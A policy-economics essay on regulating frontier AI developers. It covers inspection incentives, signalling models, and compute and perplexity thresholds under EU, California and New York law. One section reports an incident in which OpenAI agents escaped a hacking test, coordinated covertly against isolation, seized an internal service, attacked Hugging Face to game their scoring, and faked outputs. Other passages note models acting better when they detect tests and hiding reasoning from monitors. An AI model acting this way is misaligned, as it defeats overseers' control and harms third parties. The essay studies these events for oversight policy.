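An assessor can read a developer's documents, count the people who work on safety and repeat a test, but it is much harder to see how carefully those people work. An engineer who gets a strange result may spend a week finding out why, or may rerun the test until the result looks normal, and the final report could be the same in both cases. The assessor also has no results to inspect from tests that nobody ran. Models often identify a situation as a likely test and may behave better when they do, so a good test result is weaker evidence of how they behave outside tests.

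Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two further reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before its release, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. An assessor inside the company can look into both. Assessors also need expertise and repeatable tests, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said, according to EconoTimes.

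### Rewarding only the work that can be measured

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if a worker has two tasks and the employer measures and rewards only one, the worker may take effort away from the other.

Suppose a developer has a safety team of ten. Some run standard tests, which an assessor can count, and the others investigate odd behaviour, work that nobody can measure. The first person on either task adds 10 units of safety, the second adds 9, the third 8 and so on. The company values each unit at $1 million, so it assigns five people to each task and gets 80 units in total.

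Suppose the law makes each person who runs standard tests worth an extra $4 million to the company, perhaps by reducing its expected fines. The company moves two people from investigation to testing. Testing then adds 49 units of safety instead of 40, and an assessor who counts tests will report an improvement. But investigation adds only 27 units instead of 40, so total safety falls from 80 to 76. If the reward is $10 million per person, the whole team runs tests and total safety falls to 55.

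Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task is hard to measure, it can be best to reward the measured task only weakly, or not at all, because stronger rewards can draw effort away from the task that is hard to measure. Anthropic's old rule requiring full tests every three months seems to have had this effect, since its teams tested often instead of testing well.

The loss in this example depends on two assumptions. The first is that the team cannot grow. If the company hired two more people to run tests instead of moving two from investigation, total safety would rise to 89. The second is that the company already cared about both tasks. A developer that would otherwise do no safety work might respond to the law by hiring ten testers, which would raise its total safety from zero to 55 units. A rule about tests may therefore improve the least careful developers while drawing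 the most careful ones away from investigation.

Assessors inside the company can reduce the problem by making the second task partly visible. For example, they could pick 20 of last month's alerts at random and ask what happened after each one.

### What an inspection could have found before the Hugging Face break-in

During a test of their hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not realise its agents were responsible until a week after the attack.

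OpenAI then invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system into passing them.

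A test before release would have missed the research prototype that was mainly responsible, because OpenAI never intended to release it. A test of a finished product could also have been misleading. OpenAI later found that models could be over a hundred times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and tools.

An inspector who read OpenAI's documents would have learned that the tests took place in an isolated environment, as OpenAI believed. It would have been more useful to ask which activities the company monitored. OpenAI already used software to check its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had focused on models that helped its staff write code, and less on research runs. An inspector could probably have found this gap without special access to the models.

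An assessor with access to training records might have found more. In its later review, OpenAI saw that cheating had increased over the training runs that produced the prototype. Under the new pilot, METR can sample such records, but only from one training run.

Someone who could see the company's alerts would have had several warnings. By 26 May an internal team had noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious activity, which the staff on call traced to a hacking test, but they advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. They shut it down and made some repairs, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the break-in began.

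OpenAI's own employees saw all these warnings, so more access alone would not have prevented the break-in. An outsider would have needed to recognise how serious the warnings were and persuade somebody to stop the tests. That might have been easier for an assessor looking for misbehaving models than for an engineer trying to keep a service running. But an assessor in June would have had to find the important alerts among many harmless ones, which is harder than picking them out afterwards.

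OpenAI states that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company expanded that monitoring after studying this incident, so the next one may be harder to catch.

Wijk and colleagues could not say whether better safeguards would have stopped the attack, because OpenAI limited them to seven questions about the agents' behaviour. Their experience shows how much an assessment depends on access. OpenAI at first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records of the agents' work. It later invited the investigators back twice and gave them a larger set of 1,196 records, which led them to expand and revise their report considerably. The records were so long that AI systems, with worse judgement than human researchers, had to do much of the reading. About 7% of the records also contained some output the agents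 had faked.

The investigators admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings. Assessors with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about this, which is one argument for placing government evaluators inside companies, as one bill before Congress would do.

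### Partial compliance and false reassurance

Poor inspection affects signalling as well as safety. In the extension of Spence's labour market with f = 0.6 and v = 0.5, low types make only half the required improvement and produce 1.3 instead of 1.6. This leaves a quality gap of 0.7, and each high type spends 0.35 on signalling.

That calculation assumes that receivers know how poor compliance is. If they wrongly believe that everyone complies fully, they pay low types 1.6 for an output of 1.3. They also think the gap is only 0.4, so high types need to spend 0.2 to stand out.

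| Situation | Low type's true output | Gap that receivers believe in | Signalling cost per high type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No floor | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Full compliance | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Half compliance, receivers know | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Half compliance, receivers believe it is full | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A regulator who judged the law by firms' spending on signalling would think it had worked perfectly, even though it had delivered only half of the promised improvement.

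Within Spence's market, this mistake does no damage overall. The extra 0.3 that receivers pay goes to low types, and high types spend 0.15 less than they would if receivers knew the truth. The mistake does damage when people take fewer precautions because they feel safe. Suppose officials who knew about the poor compliance would check each low type's systems at a cost of 0.05, preventing accidents that cost outsiders 0.4 on average. With equal numbers of each type, false reassurance saves 0.2 for each low type (0.15 on signalling and 0.05 on checks) but causes 0.4 of harm.

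False reassurance also weakens compliance. If receivers pay 1.6 for any lawful product, a low type earns nothing extra by improving, so its only reason to comply is fear of inspection.

An accident could instead make receivers underestimate the law's effect. If it convinced them that the law had achieved nothing, they would again believe the gap was 1, and high types would again spend 0.5, which is 0.15 more than they would need to spend if receivers knew that low types had made half of the improvement.

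### The cost of inspection

Suppose better inspection raised compliance from half to full, and receivers knew about compliance in both cases. With equal numbers of each type, society would gain 0.3 in output and save 0.15 on signalling for each low type. If the extra improvement cost the low type 0.2, the net gain would be 0.25 before paying for inspections. If both types had to be inspected, an inspector could therefore spend up to 0.125 on each firm. The saving on signalling alone would not justify the inspections, because 0.15 is less than the 0.2 that the improvement costs.

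Better inspection can even increase signalling. If receivers had wrongly believed there was full compliance, and an inspector published the actual level of compliance without changing it, each high type's spending would rise from 0.2 to 0.35. The inspections might still be worthwhile, since they would end the false reassurance.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that their Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days. OpenAI provided the credits free. At that rate, computing for 250 working days would cost almost $17 million. Six assessors at $500,000 each would add $3 million, bringing the total for one developer to roughly $20 million a year. Routine inspections would probably be cheaper, because assessors would rarely have as much material to examine in a week.

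That is twice the yearly cost of the useless documents in an earlier example, so inspections would not pay for themselves even if they eliminated all of that waste. They are much easier to justify as a way to prevent accidents. The judgment-proof developer described earlier imposed an expected cost of $200 million a year on outsiders. Inspections that reduced its risk by a tenth would pay for themselves, even without any savings on wasteful signalling.

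Assessors also create some risk, because each organisation that holds a developer's secrets is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models, and had later searched METR's systems for weaknesses. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

A shortage of skilled people may limit outside assessment more than a shortage of money. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, but both Anthropic and OpenAI rely on it, and many people who could do this work could instead be making AI systems safer. If the law required inspections this deep, there would probably be enough qualified assessors for only a few developers.

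## Compute thresholds and which developers a floor reaches

A safety law has to specify which developers it covers before anyone can inspect them. California, New York and the European Union use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Careless developers below the threshold can stay as careless as before, so careful ones still have a reason to spend resources distinguishing themselves.

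### How to count operations

Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip can perform about 1.9×10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would need about a year to perform 10^26 operations. Real training takes longer because the chips never run at full capacity.

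A developer can estimate the total number of training operations before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6×10^25 operations.

Because the estimate is available early, a law can require precautions during training as well as at release. Compute is also hard to hide, since a cloud company can confirm how much a developer used without seeing the model's design. A threshold also spares small firms, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, and 10^25 about $7 million.

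Compute is only loosely related to danger. More compute usually makes a model better at predicting text, which usually makes it more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm, but each step has exceptions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk". Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using thresholds to choose which models to examine, and deciding on safeguards only after the examination.

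### What the three laws count

| | European Union | California | New York, from January 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Company test for the heaviest duties | None | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Later training of the same model | Counts | Counts | Follows California |
| Training data written by another model | The operations used to write it count | Not mentioned | Not mentioned since the 2026 amendments |

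As adopted in 2024, the AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities are comparable.

The American revenue test counts a company's revenue together with its affiliates' for the previous calendar year, so a company cannot escape it by splitting itself up. New York originally used spending instead. According to A&O Shearman's summary, that version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute, and developers that had spent over $100 million on compute in total. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that spending was preferred because most AI developers did not yet have significant revenue.

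A test based on the cost of one model would have exempted larger and larger models as computation got cheaper, while better methods were making smaller models more dangerous. At 2024 prices, $100 million bought about 1.4×10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that a dollar buys twice as much AI computation every 2.1 years, so by mid-2026 the same amount would have bought almost 2.9×10^26. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments removed this cost test for models.

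They also removed a clause that covered any model distilled from a frontier model (trained on its outputs) at a compute cost of more than $5 million. A distilled model that cost $20 million, enough for about 3×10^25 operations at 2024 prices, would have counted as a frontier model under the original act but does not under the final version.

All three laws account in some way for training that happens in stages. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, California's total includes later fine-tuning and modifications. A developer that releases a model after 9×10^25 operations and then uses another 2×10^25 to improve it has therefore crossed the threshold.

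The European count is broader because Recital 111 of the AI Act adds the operations used to generate synthetic training data. If a model takes 8×10^24 operations to train, on text that a larger model used 4×10^24 operations to write, the total is 1.2×10^25, which is above the threshold of 10^25. But recitals only guide how courts and officials read a law. A developer that bought the text from another company may also not know how many operations went into it.

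Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only the compute used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. At the time, later training usually added only about 1% to the total, and measuring it again for every modified version would have been a burden. Their argument is weaker now, because developers have since made large gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

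### How models slip under a fixed threshold

As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold covers fewer of the models that reach a given capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. They then assumed that a model's score equals k times the natural logarithm of its training compute, plus a term b that rises as methods improve. They estimated k at 0.168 and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given score therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

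A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would then take about 1.7×10^25 in a year, and would fall below even the European threshold after about 15 months. The estimate is very uncertain, with different families of models giving yearly factors from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. An earlier estimate of about 3, cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), is in the lower part of that range.

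| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | Time until fewer than 10^25 are enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 3.3×10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7×10^25 | 15 months |
| 50 times | 2×10^24 | 7 months |

Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which may need even less compute of their own. Some methods, however, help mainly in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and 4 at 10^25. Developers with little compute would benefit less from such a technique than the average suggests.

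A compute threshold can cover models that pose little risk and miss dangerous ones. At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs 2×10^26 operations to match what a rival achieves with 3.3×10^25. California would treat only the first model as a frontier model, although the two are equally capable. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would catch both, but also many weaker models. On the price trend above, a training run of that size would cost only about $3 million by the end of 2026.

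California has a slow process for changing which developers SB 53 covers. An early version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators deleted this power, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Instead, the state's technology department must recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to the California Legislature's summary, and they take effect only if the legislature passes them. By January 2027, a capability that took 10^26 operations to reach when SB 53 took effect would take about a sixth as many.

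### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

Anthropic has confirmed that capable models can fall below the American threshold. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's pretraining record. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he said that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, used fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that Anthropic confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

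Under SB 53's definition, as Goodwin (2025) summarises it, Anthropic remains a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, one model above the compute threshold. But the law requires a developer to report on a new model only if that model is itself above the threshold, so Anthropic's reports on its other models are voluntary under California law.

The gap could widen. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Since June 2026 Anthropic has asked legislators to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25.

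### Signalling when the law covers only some developers

In Spence's market, a quality floor that raised low types from 1 to 1.6 cut each high type's spending on signalling from 0.5 to 0.2. Suppose the floor covers only half the developers of each type, and customers know which ones. Careful developers (the high types) under the floor then spend 0.2, while those outside it still have to distinguish themselves from exempt rivals with a quality of 1, so they spend 0.5.

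If customers do not know which developers the law covers, every careful developer spends 0.35, just as when half the careless developers ignored the law. Average spending is the same as when customers do know, but the exempt firms now make signalling more expensive for careful developers under the law as well. This seems closer to reality for AI, because developers rarely disclose their training compute and, according to Kaplan, outsiders have tended to overestimate Anthropic's. Customers who assume that every leading model is covered will also be falsely reassured.

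One remedy would be to let exempt developers volunteer for the same rules and inspections. A careful developer would save 0.3 on signalling if customers could see that it had volunteered. A careless developer would also volunteer if the required improvement cost it less than 0.6, because volunteering would raise the price customers pay for its product from 1 to 1.6.

Exemptions from a floor on the signal have the opposite effect. A compulsory 0.4 units of education made both types of worker get 0.4 units more. If customers can see which developers are exempt, both types of exempt developer avoid that increase. SB 53 mostly requires documents, so developers may avoid some useless paperwork when the law doesn't cover them or their models. But outsiders then learn less about those developers and models, which matters if the documents are informative.

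### Stopping just short of the threshold

Developers might also stay just below a threshold on purpose. Heim and Koessler considered this unattractive, because using less compute with the same methods makes a model worse. Near the threshold, though, the loss is small. With Ho and colleagues' estimate of k, cutting a run from 1.1×10^26 operations to just under 10^26 lowers the capability score by about 0.016. The best models were improving by 0.55 a year, so the developer would give up about 11 days of progress to avoid some reports. A developer that had planned to use 2×10^26 operations would give up about 11 weeks.

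Kaplan's disclosure is not evidence that Anthropic did this. Many of Anthropic's models used considerably less than 10^26 operations, and a developer avoiding the law would have no reason to stay so far below that threshold. A company that wanted to stay exempt would also be unlikely to ask for a lower threshold.

### Perplexity as an alternative

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which tracks capability more closely than compute does. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

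Pachocki wants to slow development by having developers agree on limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A law could also use perplexity to decide which models it covers. Perplexity reflects improvements in pretraining methods, which a count of operations does not. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A regulator counting operations could have missed much of that change.

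Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports his comparison of four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
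| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also thinks developers could manipulate the measure with almost no harm to their business. His example, according to 机器之心, is changing how training slows down near the end of pretraining, which can make the loss look worse without harming the finished product. Customers don't choose a product by its pretraining loss, so they would not punish a developer for this. But a developer that wanted to look weak on a test of the finished model would have to sell a worse product or lie.

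Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. When Anthropic put four models through similar later training, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less in automated tests. Kaplan admits that this evidence is preliminary, partly because the best-behaved model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. OpenAI worries, by contrast, that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down for monitors to read.

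Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but others share some of his doubts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the proposal but notes that perplexity covers only pretraining, and that scores depend on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens. Regulators would therefore need a common test before they could apply one number to every company.

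A perplexity threshold might not age much better than a compute threshold. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that models at a fixed perplexity improve about 52% as fast as the best openly available ones. Ho and colleagues' figures imply that models at a fixed level of compute improve about 55% as fast as the frontier. The two estimates come from different models and periods, and Ivanov doubts that his applies to the leading closed models, so the similarity may be a coincidence. A perplexity threshold would probably have aged better than a compute threshold in 2026, when pretraining was improving quickly.

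### Capability tests and company-wide triggers

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger a law is meant to address. But they require a finished or nearly finished model and are not fully reliable, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure. A developer that would face new duties after a high score also has a reason not to test thoroughly. These tests are more useful for deciding what a covered developer must do than for deciding whom to cover.

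A trigger based on the whole company avoids some of these problems, because the company stays covered when it learns to train a model with less compute. Revenue is easy to check, and few companies would turn away customers to avoid paperwork. But a laboratory that has raised $5 billion and sells nothing would fall below the $500 million threshold, even if it had the most capable model in the world.

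A threshold on research compute would catch such a laboratory. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45, so doubling research compute alone speeds up progress by 37%. Kaplan also still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though single training runs now need less of it.

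It is hard to decide which research should count toward a compute threshold. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable, but would exclude narrow safety work. A company close to the limit would then gain by presenting its ordinary research as safety research, and might spend money to make that description convincing. Westover and Sheffield acknowledge that counting all of a company's work would be simpler, but prefer their narrower definition partly because it leaves compute free for safety. That is a good reason when the law caps compute, but it matters much less when the total only decides which companies the law covers, because a covered company could still do as much safety research as it liked.
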